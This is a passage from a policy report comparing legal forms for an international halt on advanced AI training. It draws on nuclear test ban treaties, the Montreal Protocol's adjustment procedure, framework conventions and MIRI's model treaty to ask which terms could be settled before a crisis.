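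Chatham House recommends treating agreement on a draft, formal consent and implementation as separate steps. Governments could then prepare without spending much at first, and leave enforcement, the sharing of burdens and limits on sovereignty to a later approval phase. That may suit an agreement on reporting incidents, but it would leave too much unsettled in an agreement on a halt. Two rival states would be most likely to get stuck on who may enter a data centre and what happens to a state that cheats, and if they put those questions off, they would have to negotiate them during the emergency.

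### A signed treaty that waits: the test ban

A government that signed a halt treaty and then rushed to train a larger model might breach its duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, though lawyers could argue either way. The main duties would take effect only after ratification and once any other condition in the text was met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

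The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it, according to *Text of the Treaty*, a summary by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. The negotiators also ruled out any date before September 24, 1998, two years after the treaty opened for signature. According to *Article XIV*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the clause, they wanted time to set up the monitoring network and for states to pass laws. They seem to have expected a wait of a few years.

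The list was one of the most contentious issues in the talks. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* says that the United States would have accepted the five recognised nuclear powers and some number of other states. China insisted on India, Israel and Pakistan as well, Russia would not join without China, and Britain also wanted a strict condition. India had said it would let other countries adopt the treaty without it, but it blocked the text in Geneva after the new clause made its ratification necessary.

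The demand made sense for China, which would otherwise have given up testing while a neighbouring rival kept the option. But the clause let any one of 44 governments stop the treaty from binding the others. Soon after the signing, Arnett warned in the chapter *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* that India's refusal could keep the treaty from gaining full legal force.

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific states have ratified it, and UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists only 35 of them as having done so. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification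 in 2023, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, so the treaty is now further from taking effect.

States that want the treaty in force hold regular conferences on how to speed up the ratifications it still needs. The fourteenth took place in September 2025. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reported that delegates feared the treaty's prospects had worsened. The conferences can put pressure on the states that have not ratified, but they cannot waive the condition that those states do so.

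The treaty has still been of some use. In November 1996 the signatories set up a commission to prepare for it, and its staff now run a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions. Only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century. It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the United States has maintained a testing moratorium since a law of October 1992, four years before anyone signed the treaty.

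The main thing missing is the right to inspect. The organisation's staff have rehearsed inspections, including one in Jordan in 2014, but they cannot demand access to a real site until the treaty is in force. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). If the treaty had been in force among the three countries, the United States could have asked for an inspection.

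Drafters of a halt treaty could reduce the risk of long delays by requiring ratification only from states whose absence would make a halt pointless. At present that probably means the United States and China. Each would still have a veto, and treaties between two countries can also wait for years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty in 1976, but neither took effect until December 1990, after new talks and a joint verification experiment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's 180-day delay between the last required ratification and entry into force would also be far too long for an AI halt, so governments would need to have their monitoring ready before the crisis. Applying the treaty provisionally before it enters into force could shorten the wait in countries whose law allows it.

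A signatory can easily leave a treaty before it takes effect by announcing that it no longer intends to join. Leaving the test ban treaty after it took effect would not be much harder. A party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026).

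### A treaty in force with dormant halt duties

States could instead ratify the whole agreement in ordinary times, with the duty to halt taking effect only on activation. NATO's founding treaty similarly binds its members at all times, but their duty to help an ally begins only with an attack. In a crisis, states would only need to activate the halt, and the voting rule would determine who could block activation. One way to set this up is a framework convention with a dormant protocol.

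Nobody appears to have published a full treaty of this kind for AI, but two proposals contain similar powers. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the head of the new agency could tighten the compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a council of fifteen states approved it. The council would decide by majority vote if its members could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The agency could also pause a training run, or a whole class of them, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

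Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which companies could train models above a compute threshold only with rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This is closer to a standby agreement than the book's draft is, because large training runs would be legal until the network paused them. The book's draft would ban them from the start, and its emergency powers would cover only the smaller runs that were still allowed.

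A standby treaty would require the most from governments in advance. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* text gives states 120 days after entry into force to find their large clusters of AI chips, register them and move them into monitored facilities. A standby treaty would need similar work before activation, since a halt could hardly begin within days if nobody knew where the chips were. Governments would have to accept inspectors and disclose their computing power while their companies were still racing. National legislatures would also have to approve a future halt without knowing when it might come.

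In return, lawful withdrawal becomes slower. The same draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. A government that met those terms could not start training a new model the following week. It could still break the terms, or give notice early if it expected activation. Each government would also decide for itself whether its supreme interests were at stake, as under the test ban.

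### Agreeing without a treaty

Two leaders could declare that they will each order a halt if a certain kind of evidence appears. A political understanding like this needs no ratification and takes little to arrange beyond the talks themselves, though the leaders would face some criticism at home. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who prefer voluntary codes and standards because they think treaties on AI are out of reach for now. In a crisis, each leader would only have to confirm that the evidence was good enough, but either could refuse.

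Such an understanding is also easy to leave. The United States treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and Trump abandoned it in 2018 without needing anyone's consent. Still, the deal gave international inspectors access to Iranian sites, so governments can agree on verification without making the agreement legally binding.

Matching national measures require even less. One government acts and invites the other to follow. The best-known case is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, which dealt mainly with tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made President George H. W. Bush worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On September 27 he announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove others from its ships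 and take its strategic bombers off alert. He promised to do this whatever the Soviet Union did. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts and took 503 long-range missiles off alert. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each added measures in January 1992.

NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the whole US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. By comparison, the two governments had needed about nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed in July 1991.

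The initiatives were fast partly because they left out verification. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe this as trading durability for speed. The two countries did not exchange data or set up any way to check each other's cuts, so it is still hard for outsiders to tell how fully each side complied. Gorbachev had also proposed talks on a binding and verifiable treaty, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one. The Soviet Union soon collapsed, and there are still no legal limits on these weapons.

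Both sides also wanted to make the cuts, which helped. Bidgood and Revill found that the US Navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships, and that a Soviet official expected savings of about 11 billion roubles. Even so, many senior Soviet officials doubted that Bush's offer was genuine. Under an AI halt, governments would have to give up something they want more of. A halt would also be easier to reverse, because a company can resume a paused training run from its last saved copy as soon as the chips are running again, while a state that has destroyed a warhead has to build another.

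Matching measures did much worse when one side did not want to stop. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and offered to keep the halt in place for as long as the United States also refrained from testing. The two countries never reached a joint moratorium, although the offer probably helped to revive talks on testing. An earlier pause in testing began in 1958 and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats that pause as a case study of restraint that later failed.

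Bidgood and Revill advise governments to choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and to tell rivals privately before announcing anything. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in Moscow on the morning of Bush's announcement, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. Even without an agreement on inspections, a government can show that it has complied, for example by inviting the other side's engineers to watch it power down a data centre.

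Two governments planning matching measures would have a standby agreement, at least an informal one, if they worked out beforehand which orders each would issue and in what sequence. The 1991 initiatives were not a standby agreement because they were improvised.

### Day 0: an illustration

A made-up case helps to compare the forms. On day 0, two governments accept that a training run in one of their countries is dangerous and that both countries must stop such work. A treaty between them takes effect once both have ratified it, and each needs its legislature's approval to ratify. Each government also needs a power under national law to order its developers to stop.

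The last column is based on the timeline of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Moscow talks lasted ten days, the governments signed the treaty eleven days later, and it entered into force 66 days after that.

| In place on day 0 | Left to do between the governments | Left to do at home | Treaty binds both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unofficial model text | Choose a text, negotiate, sign, ratify | Approve the treaty, create or find a legal power, issue the order | Later than day 87 |
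| One government's draft | Negotiate, sign, ratify | The same | Day 87 |
| Agreed but unsigned text | Sign, ratify | The same | Day 77 |
| Signed treaty | Ratify | The same | Day 66 |
| Treaty in force, halt duties dormant | Decide to activate | Issue the order under a law passed at ratification | Already in force; the halt duty begins on activation |
| Political understanding | Confirm that the condition is met | Create or find a legal power, issue the order | Never |
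| Matching national measures | Announce, and wait to see whether the other follows | The same | Never |

These dates are optimistic. The governments that met in Moscow had already been bargaining for almost five years, and their treaty required no inspectors. Either legislature could also reject a treaty on AI, as the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

The differences between the rows matter more than the dates. At the 1963 speed, having a signed treaty instead of a government draft saves only 21 days, even though it takes far more diplomacy. Ratifying before the crisis saves the most time. If two governments can manage only a signature, they also gain a public commitment, but their legislatures still have to act while the dangerous training run is going on.

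National orders could take effect much sooner than any of the unratified treaties. If both governments already had the legal power, developers in both countries might have to stop on day 1 under a political understanding or matching measures, as soon as they would under a dormant treaty. Governments sometimes have such powers. In the summer of 2026, the United States used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, though stopping a training run may require different powers. But each government could lift its order on day 2 without breaking any international duty, and neither would have a right to inspect the other's data centres without a separate agreement.

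The two governments could issue matching orders on day 1 and use the following weeks to ratify a treaty they had already signed. The orders would stop the training run, and the treaty would make it harder for either side to restart. If one legislature rejected the treaty, the halt would last only as long as both leaders chose to keep their orders in place.

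## Could a framework convention with protocols carry an AI halt?

A framework convention could carry a halt if states wrote and ratified the halt protocol before a crisis. But states usually agree first on aims, regular meetings and a secretariat. They negotiate detailed duties later, sometimes decades later, in separate agreements called protocols, each of which needs its own ratifications. Governments that followed this order for AI might enter a crisis with a convention in force but no halt protocol to activate.

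The most useful precedent is the pair of treaties that protect the ozone layer. Their members turned a planned 50% cut in a group of industrial chemicals into a near-total ban with an earlier deadline, without ratifying anything new.

### The ozone treaties

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments opened talks in 1981 and adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. (It is unrelated to the 1969 Vienna Convention on treaty law.) Some governments had wanted to adopt a protocol limiting CFCs at the same time. The United States and several partners wanted to end most use of CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, so governments adopted the convention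 without a protocol.

The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) does not limit any chemical. Members promise to take "appropriate measures", share research and report what they have done. They also have to bring in controls "should it be found" that an activity is likely to cause harm by changing the ozone layer. This duty is conditional, as a standby halt would be, but the text leaves open who makes the finding and what the controls are. The convention also set up a conference of the parties, where all members meet regularly, and a procedure for adopting protocols, and these were the parts that mattered later.

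Two months after the convention, British scientists reported severe losses of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then required a 20% cut from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998.

The last of these steps had an unusual default. Under the original wording, reproduced in *Article 2* from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, the 50% cut would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties voting, together responsible for two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Countries that used just over a third of the CFCs could therefore preserve the cut by not voting to stop it. An AI treaty could likewise have a halt begin on a set date unless the parties vote to postpone it. That would suit a danger that states expect by a certain year, but would be little help with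 one that arrives without warning.

### What the parties can change without ratifying again

The Montreal Protocol has two main procedures for change. An adjustment binds every party automatically, while an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Under the current rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the parties can adjust:

- the figure for how much damage each listed chemical does to the ozone layer
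- the figure for how much certain listed chemicals warm the climate
- the size and timing of cuts in the production and consumption of chemicals that the treaty already controls

The parties need an amendment to add a chemical to the list or remove one, to set the controls on a new chemical, or to change the treaty's institutions.

The secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties have to try for consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision takes effect six months after the UN circulates it, unless the parties choose a different date. It binds even the countries that voted against it. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus.

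In London in June 1990, the parties used both procedures. They adjusted the schedule so that industrialised countries would phase out CFCs by 2000, and they amended the protocol to cover more chemicals and create a fund for developing countries. They adjusted the schedule again in Copenhagen two years later. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets industrialised countries' CFC limit at zero from January 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and for supplying developing countries.

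The table shows the number of days from the end of each meeting until the changes took effect. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives the effective date for the Copenhagen adjustments. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a United Nations notice to members, gives the date for most of the Vienna adjustments.

| Meeting | Adjustments | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 251 days | 773 days |
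| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 301 days | 566 days |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 242 days | None adopted |
| Kigali, October 2016 | None adopted | 808 days |

Adjustment was faster, but it still took more than a year, including the notice period before the meeting. Chemical companies needed some of that time to convert their factories. An AI company can stop a training run in an afternoon, so an AI treaty could set much shorter periods.

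For AI, the equivalent would be a protocol that already limited large training runs, for example by licensing only a certain number each year. The parties could then bring about a halt by adjusting that number to zero. They could not do this with a protocol that only required governments to report AI incidents, because it would contain no limit to tighten. Introducing the first limit would take an amendment or a new protocol, which every state would have to ratify.

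Governments would also have to accept in advance that the others might outvote them. The United States and China accepted this for refrigerants, but each would probably insist on a veto over a halt in AI development. Adjustment would still save time, because each government could agree at a meeting instead of going back to its legislature, but either country could block the halt.

### Did a prepared draft speed up the Kigali Amendment?

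The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted to replace CFCs. The record of the talks only partly supports Chatham House's view that the early American draft sped up agreement.

Two island states, the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius, made the first proposal in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made their own. IISD's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016), by a service that covers environmental negotiations, records that the parties discussed the proposals every year but failed to agree on an amendment in 2012. They failed again in 2013, even though President Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that June to work together on HFCs. By 2015 the African countries had joined the islands, the North Americans and the European Union in supporting an amendment, according to IGSD (2016), an environmental policy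 institute. That November, in Dubai, the parties adopted a roadmap for negotiating one.

By July 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had four rival drafts of an amendment on HFCs, from North America, the island states, India and the European Union. The protocol's technical panel compared what each would require of developing countries. It estimated that India's schedule would avoid emissions equivalent to about 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, compared with about 76 billion for the North American one, and would cost the protocol's fund more than twice as much. The parties disagreed over who would cut first and who would pay, and a finished American text could not settle those questions. The final deal put developing countries into two groups, one freezing HFC consumption in 2024 and the other in 2028.

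Delegates adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on October 15, 2016, after seven years of negotiation and a final overnight session. It entered into force on January 1, 2019. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) notes that the amendment had the twenty ratifications it needed more than a year before that date. By July 2026, 173 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, and almost all had met their first targets.

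So the early draft did not lead to a fast agreement, though the institution around it probably helped at the end. The parties met every year, and they had a panel that could estimate the cost of each draft within months and a fund to pay for the compromise. They went from the roadmap to an amendment in less than a year.

The amendment also depended on the broad wording of the 1985 convention. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but the parties could cite the convention's general duty to protect health and the environment, which covers changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. If an AI convention had similarly broad aims, governments could later add a halt to it even if they had joined for other reasons.

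### The case for a framework convention on AI

Villalobos and Maas, of the Institute for Law & AI, make the fullest legal case for using this method for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They compare a framework convention with the "piecemeal" alternative, in which states negotiate separate, more detailed treaties on single issues.

Their main argument is that a framework convention could prevent a split into two rival treaties, which they expect if present trends continue. One treaty would bind the United States and its allies to model safety rules loose enough to protect their lead. China might organise the other among countries that felt shut out, with more emphasis on sharing the benefits of AI and stricter measures against its risks. A framework convention could bring both groups into one system because its first duties would be general enough for everyone to accept. It would also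 assure each member of a place in later negotiations.

They also argue that a convention lets states begin cooperating now and write the protocols when they know more. Regulators of a new technology face the Collingridge dilemma: early on they know too little about its effects to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. A detailed treaty written in a hurry might lock in poor rules for decades, since treaties with many members are difficult to amend.

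Villalobos and Maas accept that a treaty covering many subjects and open to every state tends to impose weak duties. Some governments will do only the minimum. States can finish a vague convention quickly, but the binding rules then wait for protocols. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. States may also join the convention but refuse the protocols, and the result could be an appearance of regulation that crowds out something better.

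They propose a hybrid, a convention with broad aims but also detailed duties where states already agree. These duties could include bans on some highly advanced systems, such as those that plan over long periods, may not be aligned with their developers' aims, or are very easy to misuse. A new or existing body would verify compliance immediately. If states would not accept that, the convention could set up a basic verification system that its conference could develop without a protocol. The convention would also list protocols that members had to negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and could reserve market access or some benefits of AI for countries that complied.

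Much of this would help a halt. Early verification matters most, because inspectors could learn their work before anyone had to stop. Economic incentives have also worked before. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave their governments a reason to join. Restricting trade in advanced AI chips, which few companies can make, might do the same.

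The weak point is that states agree on too little. Villalobos and Maas rely partly on UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024 in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but a government could vote for those and still oppose any limit on training. In late 2026 the United States and China both rejected even a slowdown. The hybrid leaves disputed matters to protocols, so a halt would have to wait for one. A deadline for negotiating that protocol would not guarantee a result. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament since 1970, and its nuclear-armed members still have their weapons.

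The Basel Convention of 1989, which Villalobos and Maas mention as a hybrid, also shows the risk of leaving terms for later. It has detailed rules on shipping hazardous waste between countries but left liability for damage to a protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but it had still not entered into force 25 years later.

### Protocols that came late or remained unfinished

Other framework conventions have mostly been slower than the ozone treaties. The UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added them, but only for industrialised countries, and it did not take effect until 2005. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and China, as a developing country, had no limit to meet. Villalobos and Maas calculate that the biodiversity convention's two best-known protocols, on genetically modified organisms and on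 sharing the benefits of genetic resources, took effect ten and twenty-one years after the convention did.

The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted under the climate convention in December 2015, entered into force in less than eleven months. This speed was possible partly because each country chooses its own emissions target and has no legal duty to reach it. A halt designed the same way would let each government decide how much AI training to stop.

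Tobacco is perhaps a more worrying example, because its protocol dealt with a less divisive subject. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention took effect in February 2005. Its first protocol was about smuggling, which costs governments tax revenue and has almost no defenders among them. Governments still took until November 2012 to adopt the protocol, and it took effect in September 2018.

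Negotiators finished the main text of the WHO Pandemic Agreement but left the hardest bargain for later. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks, and asked negotiators to bring an annex on pathogens and vaccines to its May 2026 meeting. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers taking part would make 20% of their production of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO in a pandemic. Poorer countries did not want to hand over samples and then wait for vaccines, while countries with large drug industries were wary of binding their companies.

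The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts its annex, and it then needs sixty ratifications to enter into force. Linking the agreement to the annex prevents governments from accepting the easy part and ignoring the rest, but it also allows a dispute over the annex to hold up everything else. Negotiators would run the same risk if they settled the aims of an AI convention and left the inspection terms for later.

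The ozone treaties moved faster for reasons that only partly apply to AI. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few train the most advanced AI models. But chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, so governments could ban CFCs without giving up refrigeration. A more capable AI model has no obvious substitute. During a halt, companies could keep selling their existing models, but they would lose whatever they expected to gain from the next ones.

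### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024, after about two years of negotiation. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI.

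Countries that ratify the convention must make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. For example, they must assess risks and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may apply the same duties or deal with the risks in another way.

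The convention's exemptions would leave out most of what a halt has to cover. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside it altogether. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. A company training a new frontier model is a private developer working on an unreleased system, so the convention might not cover it. The provision closest to a halt requires each government to consider whether to suspend or ban certain uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights or democracy. Each government makes that judgement alone and may decide that no ban is necessary.

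GPPi thinks the compromises made the treaty more widely acceptable and easier to adapt to new technology, but expects the exemptions to weaken it. China took no part in the negotiations, and Villalobos and Maas point out that a state outside the original group can join only if all existing parties consent. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. GPPi thought its effect would depend on whether countries outside Europe ratified it and on how governments carried it out. Its main achievement has been to get governments on both sides of the Atlantic to accept a binding text on AI, but even wide ratification would not let them use it to stop a training run.

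### Where a halt would fit in the Cass-Beggs proposal

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a convention with much more room for a halt. Their paper comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They suggest nine possible protocols in three groups:

- **Benefits:** access to safe AI tools, use of AI for global public goods, and sharing the income from AI
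- **Risks:** public safety, concentration of power, mass manipulation, and military use
- **Decisions:** legitimate choices about future AI, and worldwide discussion of human-level and possibly sentient AI

Governments could negotiate these separately, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with public safety because the harm could be catastrophic and might come within a few years. A core group of countries could adopt that protocol first, although it would eventually have to apply everywhere. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world:

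1. Negligible risk: no common restrictions.
2. Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence that meets common standards.
3. Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
4. Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist.

A halt would belong in the fourth tier. The protocol would create a council of governments to set the risk thresholds, a scientific commission to assess the risks, and an agency to monitor compliance. In a crisis, the council could lower the risk it would tolerate, or experts could find that a whole class of new models belonged in the top tier. Either decision would require development to stop and would not need a new treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol's parties ended CFC production by adjusting an existing limit.

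Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI advances rapidly and nobody can reliably control it. The joint laboratory would then refrain from training the most powerful models too. A halt would be far easier to carry out and check if all the most advanced work were in that laboratory than if it were spread across many competing companies. But states would first have to build the laboratory and persuade their own companies to leave that work to it, which may be as hard as agreeing to halt.

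The proposal is an outline, so it leaves open the questions most likely to delay a halt. The main text gives the council no voting rule or deadline. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also accept that methods for measuring an AI system's risk are at an early stage, so a government whose company was ahead could argue that its new model belonged in the second tier. They recommend acting on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range, which would make a halt easier to start but might make states less willing to join.

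Military AI would also need a clear rule. The safety protocol would forbid dangerous development anywhere under a state's effective control, and that ought to cover its armed forces. But governments might treat a separate protocol on military use as a reason for exempting their own laboratories from the safety protocol.

### What a dormant halt protocol would need

Protocols are ordinarily optional for members of the parent convention, but a halt protocol would have to be mandatory. Otherwise, the countries that mattered most might join the convention and decline the halt. Drafters could make accepting the protocol a condition of joining. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does something similar by requiring each new member to accept at least two of its protocols. The condition would probably reduce membership, but a convention that included the halt protocol and had leading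 AI countries as members would be more useful in a crisis than a larger one without the protocol.

The protocol would also need a different test for entry into force from the Kigali Amendment's, which any twenty parties could meet, whether or not they made HFCs. The original Montreal Protocol had a better test. It required at least eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances. An AI protocol could instead require ratification by countries that hold a set share of the world's computing power, with the share high enough that the protocol could not enter into force without both the United States and China.

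Most protocols bring their duties into force on a published schedule. A halt protocol would instead need two starting dates. The chip registers and inspections would start when the protocol enters into force, and the duty to stop training would start on activation.

Activating the halt would have to bind the parties without another ratification, as an ozone adjustment does, but within days. No meeting under the ozone treaties could work that quickly. Any party to the Vienna Convention can request an extraordinary meeting, but a third of the others must support the request, and they have six months to do so. A halt protocol would need delegates who could meet within hours and already had authority to decide. The network of national AI safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues would empower to pause development is one candidate, though governments might prefer to make the decision themselves.

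Drafters would also have to remove or restrict some of the usual ways a country can opt out. When the parties to the ozone treaties adopt a new technical annex, a country can usually stay out by objecting within six months. That does little harm if the annex contains a reporting format, but a single objection by the leading AI country could defeat a halt. That country could also withdraw. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice for withdrawal, and a halt protocol would need at least that, plus a rule that withdrawal could not take effect soon after activation.

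The parties would also have to keep the text current while it was on standby. A compute threshold that covers only the most dangerous models in one year may miss them a few years later, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The parties could update such thresholds through a version of the ozone adjustment procedure and require ratification only for changes to the basic duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's model treaty, proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, which would give officials some experience before the strictest rules applied.

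A dormant protocol gives its members little to do. The parties to the ozone treaties review data and argue over exemptions every year, so their officials know the rules and each other. The nuclear guidelines that preceded the Chernobyl conventions were voluntary and often went unused. To gain experience, members of a halt protocol would need regular exercises in which governments convened the decision-making body, sent inspectors to real data centres and had companies practise stopping a training run.

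## Which terms can be settled before a crisis, and which must wait?

States could settle most of a halt agreement in advance, including its purpose, who makes decisions, what inspectors may do and how to handle disputes. Numbers such as the compute threshold go out of date within a year or two, so negotiators can agree only on a starting value and a rule for changing it. Four questions depend heavily on what has gone wrong: how much AI work to stop, for how long, what to do about existing models, and whom to compensate.

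In November 2025, MIRI published a model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with comments on each of its fifteen articles. It is detailed enough to use as a test case for sorting terms into those that can be settled before a crisis and those that must wait. It would start as an agreement between the United States and China, and other countries would join later. Like the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, it has no activation clause and no condition for entry into force, so negotiators would have to add both to make it a standby agreement.

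The table sorts the draft's terms by when states could settle them. This sorting is an inference, because MIRI wanted the whole text to apply at once.

| Article | Settle in advance | Agree on a starting value and update it | Decide in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose | The ban on building superintelligence | | |
| II. Definitions | How to count FLOP | Compute thresholds, size of a covered chip cluster | |
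| III. Institutions | Council, technical body, voting rules | Budget shares | |
| IV. Training | Reporting and approval of large runs | List of permitted training methods | Which runs stop, which are exempt |
| V. Chip locations | Duty to declare chips | The chip register | How soon small clusters must move |
| VI. Chip production | Monitoring of factories | Yearly production limit | Whether production continues |
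| VII. Chip use | Inspectors' access to data centres | Monitoring methods | Which chips to switch off |
| VIII. Research | The power to restrict research | Which research is restricted | Urgent additions |
| IX. Checks on research | A national agency with penalties | Whom to interview | |
| X. Inspections | Deadlines, protection for whistleblowers | Yearly quota, list of inspectors | Which sites to visit |
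| XI. Disputes | Procedure and deadlines | | The remedy |
| XII. Use of force | Limits on it, if states accept the article | | Whether to act |
| XIII. Tests of models | The right to test | The tests themselves | What to publish |
| XIV. Revision | Who can amend the text | | |
| XV. Length and exit | Notice period, duties on leaving | | When the halt ends |
| Not in the draft | Activation, entry into force, a method for compensation | | The sums to pay |

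### Terms that states could fix now

In Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone else from doing so on its territory. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that test to an unfinished model, so the article also treats any AI development that breaks the training limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to measure the training run. Negotiators could agree on this presumption years ahead, because it works whatever the limits are.

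Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. A technical body sits under the Council, led by a director-general who can serve up to two four-year terms. States would have to agree on these institutions first, because most of the other articles rely on the technical body to fill in or update their details.

Taiwan's participation should also be settled early, because it would be much harder to arrange in the middle of an emergency. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would object to its joining as a state. MIRI suggests copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

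Inspection rights also depend little on the details of a crisis. Under the draft, inspectors from both countries would be present at training sites and would have to approve each large run in writing. Article X provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

However, the council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a much larger council vote against it within twelve hours, and neither of the two states concerned can vote. A council of two cannot copy this rule, but each country could have a yearly quota of inspections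 that the other may not refuse.

A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then require more monitoring, demand that the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. These steps also need consensus, so they would work against a third country but not against either of the two that matter most.

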